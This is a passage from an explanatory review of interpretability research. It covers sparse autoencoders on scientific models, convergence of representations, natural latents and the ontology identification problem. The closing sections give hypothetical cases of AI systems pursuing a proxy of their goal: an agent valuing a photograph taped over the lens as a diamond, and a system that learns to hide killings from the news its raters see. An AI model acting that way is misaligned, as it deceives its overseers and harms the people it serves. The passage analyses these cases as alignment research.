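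These matches are somewhat expected, because PolarBERT receives the charge and auxiliary flag of every pulse as inputs, and its first stage of training required it to predict the total charge. A probe could recover total charge almost perfectly before the model was trained to estimate direction (R² of 0.997) and slightly less well afterwards (0.960).

The researchers then trained a second small network, the uncertainty head, to predict the direction head's error from the same 256 numbers. The table shows how removing features affected each head. The last column is the factor by which the predicted error changed, calculated after adding one degree to each predicted error.

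| Features removed | Change in direction error | Factor on predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events (1 feature) | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| Auxiliary activity (1 feature) | 0.00° | 0.94 |
| All features that favour clean events (194) | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| All features that favour auxiliary events (135) | −0.01° | 0.92 |

The direction head hardly used the named features, while the uncertainty head relied on the named features for clean events. This makes sense because a bright, clean event should be easier to reconstruct wherever the neutrino came from. The evidence about the single auxiliary feature is weak, because only one of the three dictionaries that had such a feature showed a clear effect on the uncertainty head.

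One feature related to brightness did affect the direction head. Its average activation rose with total charge, but it failed the controls, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did not count it as a brightness feature. Removing it increased the direction error by 15 degrees for bright, clean events. Turning it up also increased the error, so the head did not use it as a measure of brightness. Whatever the feature represents, the direction head seems to depend on it staying near its normal value. In one of the four dictionaries, the group of features for clean events included a similar feature, and removing that group changed the output by about 10 degrees.

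To find out what else the direction head depended on, the researchers calculated how its output responded to small changes in the 256 numbers. One axis accounted for 98% of the total response across all events, and a separate set of events gave almost the same axis. This axis did not align with any validated feature, or with probes for charge, auxiliary activity, error or the neutrino's angle from the vertical. But a minority of events with large responses made up most of that total. For the typical event, the axis captured none of the response, so it is not a single hidden variable behind every prediction.

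The protocol may also have made the direction head's variables harder to name. Some features varied smoothly with the neutrino's true direction, but none passed the controls. The standard controls compare events with similar true directions, so any feature that tracked direction itself would fail them. If the researchers used the same controls for these features, the failures are poor evidence that the model lacks readable directional features.

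The uncertainty head was useful for selecting accurate predictions. The median direction error was 51.3 degrees over all events, 20.2 degrees for the brightest 20%, and 3.2 degrees for the 20% with the lowest predicted error. A linear formula on the same 256 numbers did just as well, so the dictionary was not needed for this accuracy, but it showed which physical quantities the prediction partly depends on.

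### An Alzheimer's signal in fragment length

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to genome models. Migliorini and colleagues cite the example of Evo 2, which models DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the company's study of Pleiades, Prima Mente's model with 7 billion weights. Pleiades learned from human DNA, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and from methylation, a chemical marking that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood samples of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

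Nine sparse features accounted for most of the performance of the Alzheimer's classifier, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to be the main signal, because earlier research had linked changes in methylation to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

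Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. It calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, kept the 11 most consistently useful, and combined them in a simple formula. On 25 people from a separate study, the formula had an AUROC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95), compared with 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) for a similar formula based on methylation. These intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better signal. Length could also be associated with the disease for reasons unrelated to biology, such as how clinics handled the samples. Goodfire acknowledges this kind of confounding is possible and that establishing a mechanism would take experiments.

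### What counts as a new concept

Like fragment length, hobnailing is an old concept that may have a new use. Pathologists use the term for tumour cells that bulge into the hollow centre of a gland. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on more than 120 million image patches from 32 types of cancer. They then examined which features a classifier used to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine which drugs a lung cancer patient should receive. Two of the most influential features showed hobnailing, which they report nobody had recognised as a sign of the mutation. Across 530 patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, so they explain only about 4% and 11% of the variance.

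A new concept would have to group cases in a way that no existing term does, not just connect two familiar concepts, and the grouping would have to remain useful outside the model it came from. The tyrosine recombinase feature might qualify if its two positions share a function that biologists have not described. It might equally mark a known part of the enzyme that Swiss-Prot does not list separately.

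The clearest success would be a feature that researchers could not name at first and that an experiment later confirmed. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes candidates in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with a high melting temperature marked known stabilising factors, such as disulfide bonds, as well as amino acids that nobody had characterised. Researchers could replace those amino acids and measure whether the melting temperature falls.

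Some tests of a feature don't need a laboratory. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues added artificial auxiliary pulses to their events, and the auxiliary feature became stronger, as expected from its name. Kim and colleagues trained a second model to draw tissue from activations, so pathologists could watch the image change as a feature increased. Tests like these can show what a feature responds to, whether or not the feature has a name. They can't show that it corresponds to anything important in nature, because a feature that responds to batch effects would pass them too.

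### Features that change with the dictionary

A feature is also a doubtful candidate for a new concept if it disappears when researchers repeat the training. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2025) for the finding that dictionaries can differ substantially between random seeds. The neutrino study had this problem to some extent. All four dictionaries contained a version of the feature for bright, clean events, and it passed every validation test in three of them. The auxiliary feature passed every test in only one.

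Choi and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the encoder, which has to choose the active features in a single step. To test this, they built artificial activations from a known dictionary and measured how well different methods recovered it. One common type of sparse autoencoder found directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when the dictionary had about 3,000 entries, but only 0.18 when it had about 12,000. Their own method, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each example, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

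On real vision and language models, the improvement was smaller. Matched features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, about 18% above the average of six existing methods but only 2% above the best of them. Agreement on when the features were active improved more, by 13% over the best existing method. The models were small and none was trained on scientific data, so it is unclear how much the method would help with models of proteins or neutrinos.

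Dictionary size also affects which concepts get separate features. Broad features often split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, a problem for which Beattie and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), among others. Choi and colleagues found one feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary and six related ones in a larger one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Unrelated concepts can also merge into one feature when the dictionary is too small. Peng and colleagues describe a feature in a dictionary of about 4,000 entries that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Their largest dictionary had separate features for these.

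Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its parts. This happened with a feature for the prefix "a". Middle-sized dictionaries replaced it with features for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "ap", and the largest ones recovered it. This loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so some splitting may result from too strict a limit on active features. They also trained dictionaries on different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These tests used models of text, which covers a much wider range of topics than most scientific data sets.

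The number of features that match a database can depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can split one feature for a protein domain into six, and all six may count as matches even though the model has not changed. The share of concepts matched is less sensitive to this, but it still depends on the dictionary having enough features to cover the concepts.

### Naming only what matches

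Databases also introduce bias because they record what biologists have already studied, and their coverage can be thin. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025. A feature that matches nothing in a database may be meaningless, or it may represent something real that nobody has catalogued. Researchers tend to show readers the features they can name, which makes a model's concepts look more familiar than they are. A lenient scoring rule can also hide something new, for example by counting a feature for two positions as a match for a domain of several hundred.

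A fairer test would draw features at random and report how many an expert could interpret, as Claye and colleagues did. It would also help to write down a feature's proposed meaning before checking it on new data. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues came close to this by using one set of events to propose meanings and another to test them.

Some researchers respond to these problems by using sparse autoencoders for a narrower purpose. Beattie and colleagues cite Peng and co-workers, who argued in 2025 that the method is better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. The neutrino study supports the claim about known concepts. A linear probe separated events with large direction errors from those with small ones at an AUROC of 0.925, but no single sparse feature passed the tests for this concept. Probes also recovered much of the information about whether an event was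 compact or elongated, and there was no validated feature for that either. When researchers know what they are looking for and have labels, a probe will usually do better because it can combine information from the whole representation.

Unknown concepts have no labels to train a probe on, and the weaknesses of a sparse autoencoder matter less for them. Goodfire needed the dictionary only as a source of the idea that fragment length was worth measuring. It could then calculate the lengths directly, so it would not have mattered if another random seed had produced seven features for length instead of nine. This defence of sparse autoencoders works well when a feature leads to a quantity that people can measure without the model. It is weaker for the features that Boltz-2 uses on ligands, because until someone can say what those features measure, people can observe them only by running Boltz-2.

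## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

A feature that appears in only one model may be an accident of its training. If models with different designs and data repeatedly learn the same variables, those variables are more likely to reflect the world, and people might use them too. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has defended a strong version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a fairly small number of high-level quantities summarise most of what matters for prediction in the physical world, human concepts largely correspond to these quantities, and a wide variety of learners will find them.

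*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a good enough learner might infer the event from either one.

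Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. Adding tasks is like pushing the pendulum, which gave a reason to prefer angle and velocity that free swinging did not.

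### Comparing neighbours

Researchers can't usually compare two models unit by unit, because the models may have different numbers of units and nothing says which unit corresponds to which. They compare instead which inputs each model treats as similar. A common measure of the similarity of inputs i and j is the inner product of their activations:

K(i, j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j)

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The score is the average proportion of items that the two lists share, with each picture matched to its caption. Identical similarity structures would score 1, and unrelated ones would score about 0.01.

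Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores, but the highest was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones.

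They support the hypothesis with a calculation about an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and a suitable network, the best solution satisfies

f(x_a) · f(x_b) = log [ P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a) P(x_b)) ] + constant

where P(x_a, x_b) is the probability of seeing the two observations close together. Pictures and captions correspond one to one with events, so these probabilities are the same for both, and the two networks end up with the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that a description may not capture what it is like to watch a solar eclipse.

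### What later tests found

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. A small collection may contain only a few vehicles besides a given car, so both models select them as its nearest neighbours. In a large collection, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car in any pose.

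The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as one of heat for a tick or echoes for a bat.

A separate problem is that similarity scores can rise by chance. Wider layers increase some scores even when two representations are unrelated. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and recalculating the score. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the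 corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a global measure called linear CKA, which takes all pairwise similarities into account at once, the correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

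This correction may remove too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold τ can rise with model size when researchers take the best of many layers. For the early LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and global similarity into −0.85. When Shi, Han and colleagues compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

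Shi and colleagues also say that the change of scale explains at least part of the drop in scores that Koepke and colleagues found, since ten neighbours among millions lie much closer together than ten among a thousand. This explanation seems incomplete, because Koepke and colleagues found that scores for pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew. Models can therefore agree about fine details when they learn from the same kind of data.

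Studies also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that the answer depends on the captions. The correlation between neighbour overlap and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the content of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with neighbour overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their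 capacity are unlikely to explain similarity fully, because a representation also depends on the data.

Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, scores between the best vision and language models were above 0.3. This was higher than for CLIP, which learned explicitly to match pictures with text. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. Partial convergence between vision and language is therefore well supported, though the evidence is better for broad categories than for details.

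### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models offer a test closer to the concepts of physics and chemistry. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some received molecules as strings of text, some received them as atomic positions, and others worked with proteins. The text-based and position-based models treated many of the same small molecules as similar. Sequence-based and structure-based protein models agreed nearly twice as closely as the best comparable pairs of small-molecule models.

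Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model. The intrinsic dimension of the representations depended more on the data than on the model. Across quite different model designs, it was about 5 for small, simple molecules and about 10 for a varied set of materials. This satisfies the weakest sense of a match, having the right number of variables, although nobody knows the right number for these data sets.

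The MACE-OFF models were accurate on small molecules but represented them differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry. As evidence, they cite Orb V3, which is near the centre of the group and does much better on a broader test. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that accuracy on the original task was not enough to make the models converge.

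The most important result came from large, complex molecules unlike those in most of the models' training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly on these molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same information. They had converged on an encoding that left out features needed to describe the molecules accurately. Someone who looked only at the agreement might have wrongly concluded that the models had found the right variables.

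On familiar materials, models with the same training data were more similar than models with the same design, but on the unfamiliar molecules, design mattered more. Some of the apparent convergence on the structure of matter may therefore come from training on the same few popular databases.

### Agreement between models is not agreement with people

A perfect similarity score would not show that two models use human concepts. Suppose one network has separate units for the pendulum's angle and velocity, while a second network has units for their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The second pair is a rotation of the first, and rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so the two networks would score 1 on every measure described so far. Yet only the first has separate units for the textbook quantities. Two networks that both used the scrambled variables u and v would also score 1,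 even though neither used the textbook quantities.

A low score doesn't show that two models have different concepts either. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studies scores that match individual units between networks. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other mixes three equally, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks contain the same features. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks that stored the same features in different mixtures. Sparse autoencoders raised the scores considerably when the networks had room for enough of the features. In larger image networks, the autoencoders raised the score in three of the four layers tested. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might have created some of the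 new similarity instead of revealing it.

The neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) argues in *The physics of representation* that there is no single correct space in which to compare patterns of activity, which is a more general reason for caution. Critics of the Platonic hypothesis make related objections to its conclusion. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, without a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different kinds of data align, but calls the further claim about an underlying reality unclear and unmotivated.

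Evidence about human concepts has to include a comparison with people. Huh and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with colours. They arranged colours in two ways, one based on which colours tend to appear together in pictures and the other on language models trained on text. Both arrangements roughly matched human perception, with similar colours close together.

Yet people wrote the text, and engineers design cameras around human vision, so the agreement might come from the world, from how humans see, or from both. The same doubt applies to most comparisons between vision and language models, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Models trained on radio signals or chemical sensor readings, with no human descriptions, would better test whether the world alone is enough to produce agreement.

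### Two agents who make the same predictions

These experiments measure whether learners agree but don't establish when they must. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with their own latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever variables he uses. The result depends on two conditions.

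A variable M mediates between the two parts if they are independent once its value is fixed:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

For example, two batches of flips of a biased coin are related, because many heads in one batch make heads more likely in the other. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias is a mediator.

A variable R is redundant if each part alone is enough to work it out:

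R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For instance, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any one patch shows it. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

The central theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. The argument is short when the variables have finitely many possible values. Suppose R could still be either red or blue once M is known. Then X₁ has some chance of implying red, and X₂ has some chance of implying blue. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so there is also some chance that both happen at once. But this is impossible, because X₁ and X₂ always imply the same value of R. Knowing M must therefore leave only one possible value of R.

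If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variables are guaranteed to determine it, since hers is redundant and his mediate between the two parts. His variables mediate because they explain the whole connection between the parts.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which is a valid mediator because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. If Alice's variable can be calculated from whatever Bob uses, it can therefore be calculated from X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it can be calculated from X₂ as well. Her variable is then redundant, and since it also explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, it is a natural latent.

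If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each determines the other, so the two are recodings of the same information.

### Temperature and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell's main example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Temperature is approximately redundant because it can be estimated from either of two small regions of the gas that are some distance apart. It also approximately mediates between the two regions because, once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one provide almost no information about those in the other.

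The approximation is very good. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so their average energy of motion gives the temperature to about one part in 200 million. If Alice rounds the temperature to a hundredth of a degree, she will almost always get the same answer from two such regions.

The theorem allows for small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with the coin. Carol does not know its bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (here, the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

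The two medians are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair. On average, someone who saw only the second batch would be left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, where a full bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. According to the theorem, the uncertainty that remains after learning the bias is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

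A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well within the bound. The median is not a natural latent. Batches of flips from coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time nearly always have the same median, so the median doesn't explain why a batch with 900 heads tends to follow another with about 900.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, but the function could be extremely complicated. Suppose Bob's latent variable is a list of the position and velocity of every molecule in one region of the gas. Alice can calculate the temperature from this list, as the theorem guarantees, but Bob need not have any variable for temperature. In terms of the five senses of a match, the theorem ensures that Bob has the information, but not that the quantity has its own unit or that Bob uses it.

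The theorem also does not distinguish a natural latent from a recoding of it. If temperature is a natural latent, so is any invertible function of temperature. The theorem therefore does not refute Quine's argument that different theories can fit the same observations, although it limits how much the information in those theories can differ.

Wentworth and Lorell offer a further reason to expect learners to represent natural latents directly. Every mediator determines a natural latent, so the natural latent contains the least information a mediator can have. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a bottleneck should therefore tend to represent the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuition and do not prove it. The failed attempts to compress the pendulum video directly into two numbers show that training can fail to find the smallest adequate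 description.

### When the premises hold

The premise that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is least plausible when one of them is an AI system that predicts better than people, and AI systems are often built to do that. But the theorem still applies to any two parts of the world that Alice and Bob agree about, so a model could forecast storms better than meteorologists and still share their concept of temperature. The agreement about those parts has to be exact, because the theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but not for differences between the agents' predictions.

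Alice and Bob must also divide the world in the same way. Suppose Bob divides the gas into two parts, the positions of all the molecules and their velocities, instead of into regions. In an ideal gas at equilibrium, the positions carry no information about the temperature, so temperature is no longer redundant. The positions and velocities are also independent of each other, so Bob needs no latent variable to connect them. Alice therefore has no guarantee of finding temperature in his model.

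The size of the parts a learner observes also matters. Ten gas molecules determine the temperature only to within about 26%, so a learner that observed a gas ten molecules at a time would have much less reason to represent temperature than one that observed it a cubic millimetre at a time. Physics uses different variables at different scales for similar reasons, so learners that observe the world at different scales might not arrive at the same concepts.

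Bob's latent variables must explain all of the connection between the two parts. In a network with a strict bottleneck, the numbers in the bottleneck meet this condition because the prediction depends on the input only through them. But in a transformer, later positions can draw on earlier ones at every layer, so the activations at one layer and position rarely carry everything that connects two parts of a text, and a single feature from a sparse autoencoder almost never does. The guarantee then covers some large collection of the model's activations, and researchers still have to find which function of them gives the human concept.

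Finally, a natural latent may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that shared value is fixed. People's height and weight don't meet this condition. They are correlated, but people of the same height vary in weight, so no informative function of height always equals a function of weight. Approximate natural latents are easier to find, as the gas shows, but the theorem doesn't establish how common they are. This empirical part of the natural abstraction hypothesis has been tested much less than the similarity of neural networks.

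Wentworth and Lorell cite everyday evidence that different learners arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. This suggests that people divide the world in similar ways, but babies also have similar brains and bodies and observe the world at the same scale. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the findings of Huh and colleagues, though later tests have narrowed the scope of those findings.

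### Conserved quantities and fast-changing ones

The theorem seems to favour quantities that stay constant over quantities that change quickly. This is an inference from Wentworth and Lorell's discussion of random processes, since they do not apply the theorem to the systems in the earlier experiments. They consider a process whose state has one component that almost never changes over some period and another that becomes thoroughly mixed. They expect the first component to be an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period.

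Suppose small disturbances shift each swing of a pendulum by a random 1% of a cycle but leave its energy unchanged. After 10,000 swings, the shifts add up to about a whole cycle, so the starting phase is little help in predicting the final phase. The pendulum's state at either time still determines its energy, and given the energy, the two states are nearly independent. Energy is therefore a natural latent between the two times, while angle and velocity are not. With friction, energy would qualify only if the phase became unpredictable well before the energy had noticeably decayed.

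Over a sixtieth of a second, by contrast, the pendulum's state in one pair of frames almost completely determines its state in the next, and vice versa, so the natural latent is the whole state. Any recoding of the state would do equally well, including energy and phase or the scrambled pair u and v. The theorem would then guarantee that angle and velocity can be calculated from another accurate learner's variables, but it would give no reason to expect that learner to represent them as separate variables.

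If this inference is right, we have the strongest reason to expect shared concepts for quantities such as energy, angular momentum and the shape of an orbit. The orbit experiments partly fit this pattern. In the model that received 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse, which stay constant throughout the orbit, were easier to read than the force, which changes from moment to moment. But averaging out noise also explains that result. A better test would be to train several networks to predict a slightly irregular pendulum over short and long intervals, then check whether the networks trained on long intervals all encode energy but lose information about the phase.

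### Clearer concepts, then alien ones

Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the internal workings of neural networks, has suggested that their convergence with human concepts may be temporary. In his conjecture, described in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat better ones are harder because they can't yet express the right concepts and rely on confused ones. As models approach human ability, their concepts would become clearer and more like ours. Beyond human ability, their concepts would become increasingly alien, because the models would find useful ones that people don't have.

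Some evidence suggests that concepts become clearer in larger models. Features from a large version of the protein model ESM-2 matched more than twice as many known concepts as those from a small one. The similarity between strong vision models is weaker evidence, since their representations can be alike without matching human concepts.

Evidence that concepts later become alien is much weaker. Nobody has named Boltz-2's most important features for ligands, but people may not have looked closely enough. In the orbit experiments, the more accurate model's variables were less like Newton's but more like Kepler's. Koepke and colleagues found that similarity to vision models levels off, but this doesn't test the conjecture either, because it doesn't measure similarity to human concepts.

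Olah's conjecture and the natural abstraction hypothesis could both be partly right. A model that surpassed people might keep the natural latents people already use and add others for things people have never measured. People could still calculate the old concepts from the model's variables wherever the theorem's premises held, but the calculation might become harder as the model's descriptions of the same things became more efficient.

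Researchers could test Olah's conjecture in a field where successive models have gone from well below to well above the best human performance. They would draw features at random from each model and ask experts to name them and predict when they would be active, without telling the experts which model each feature came from. The conjecture implies that the experts' success should rise and then fall as the models improve. To tell alien concepts from merely unfamiliar ones, the researchers would also need to teach the experts some of the features they could not name and see whether they could learn to recognise them.

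## The ontology identification problem

People state goals and ask questions using human concepts. If an AI system models the world in other terms, someone has to find what those concepts correspond to in its model. Researchers first studied this problem with hypothetical agents whose goals a programmer writes by hand, and later with neural networks that learn their own variables.

### A goal about diamonds

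Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a wiki article on AI alignment, gives the standard example. An agent must turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent whose model represents every object as a collection of indivisible atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the goal is a line of code that counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

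The agent then sees experiments which show that atoms have nuclei. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on wanting diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. If the agent can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of the experiments is an enormous computer, built from such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that imagined computer and ignore the diamonds in our world.

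The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since something could underlie quarks. Even if they know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know how the agent's model represents one. The representation problem would probably arise first, because a system could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

Even a good translation leaves some choices open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as the more common carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. The original definition doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the programmers didn't know about neutrons. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone could know everything about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

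A commenter on the article objects that the problem arises only because the goal is written by hand. An agent that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning process to update the meaning when its model of physics changed. This is a good reason not to write goals by hand, but the agent then has to learn the intended meaning from limited examples.

### A map between two models

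One early proposal for translating a goal automatically comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It applies to models with a finite list of hidden states. For the old model, let T₀ˣ be the table of probabilities that action x leads from one state to another, and let A₀ give the probability of each sensor reading in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the same tables for the new model. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ in the other direction, such that

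ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁, A₁ψ ≈ A₀

The first condition starts from a state of the new model. Translating it into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give the new model's own prediction. The second condition is the same test in reverse, and the other two require both models to expect the same sensor readings. The score to minimise is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two sides. The old utility U₀ then carries over as an average:

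U₁(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best of ten searches matched the ends correctly and divided the middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

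A smaller case shows how the method can fail. Suppose the old model of a vault has two states, "diamond in vault" and "diamond gone", and a camera that shows which is true. The new model has three states, because a thief may have taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The only action is to wait, which changes nothing. The best map φ is

| | Diamond present | Diamond gone, lens clear | Diamond gone, photograph on lens |
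|---|---|---|---|
| "Diamond in vault" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Diamond gone" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The map that sends both "diamond present" and "photograph on lens" to the old model's "diamond in vault" scores 2 bits, the lowest possible. Translating either state into the old model and back gives an even guess between the two, which adds one bit to the score for each state. If the map sent the photograph to "diamond gone", the old model would predict an empty pedestal where the camera shows a diamond, and the score would be infinite. Under the lowest-scoring map, a utility of 1 for "diamond in vault" gives the photograph a utility of 1 as well.

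Adding an action that exposes the trick helps only partly. Suppose the agent can also wipe the lens, which removes the photograph in the new model and does nothing in the old one. Neither state in the old model then fits the photograph, and the best compromise treats it as roughly 70% "diamond in vault". An agent that had lost the diamond would still prefer the photograph to a clear view of the empty pedestal.

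The method compares only the effects of actions and the sensor readings, so it has no information about what the programmer meant by "diamond". De Blanc also calls it ad hoc and too slow for large models. It is also difficult to apply to a neural network, which doesn't come with a list of states.

### Values in a person's own model

De Blanc's agent at least starts with a utility for every state in its old model. In the post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what human values apply to. People care about things such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. They don't need to care about the underlying physics, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Human values therefore depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world, and some of these variables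 may correspond to nothing real. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, for example, but an accurate model contains no ghosts.

The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to say what makes a correspondence correct. An AI system that used the person's model might make bad predictions, but if it used a better model, the things the person cares about might not be defined in it.

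Asking people to choose between options does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a system shows people pictures from possible futures, and they rank a future lower when they notice mass graves in the news. The system may learn to keep killings out of the news. It could describe its actions instead, but people may lack the concepts to judge them, as a premodern thinker would with genetic engineering.

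Many human concepts are more likely than "ghost" to match something a very different learner would represent. The word "tree", for example, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even such a learner would have a reason to notice the pattern.

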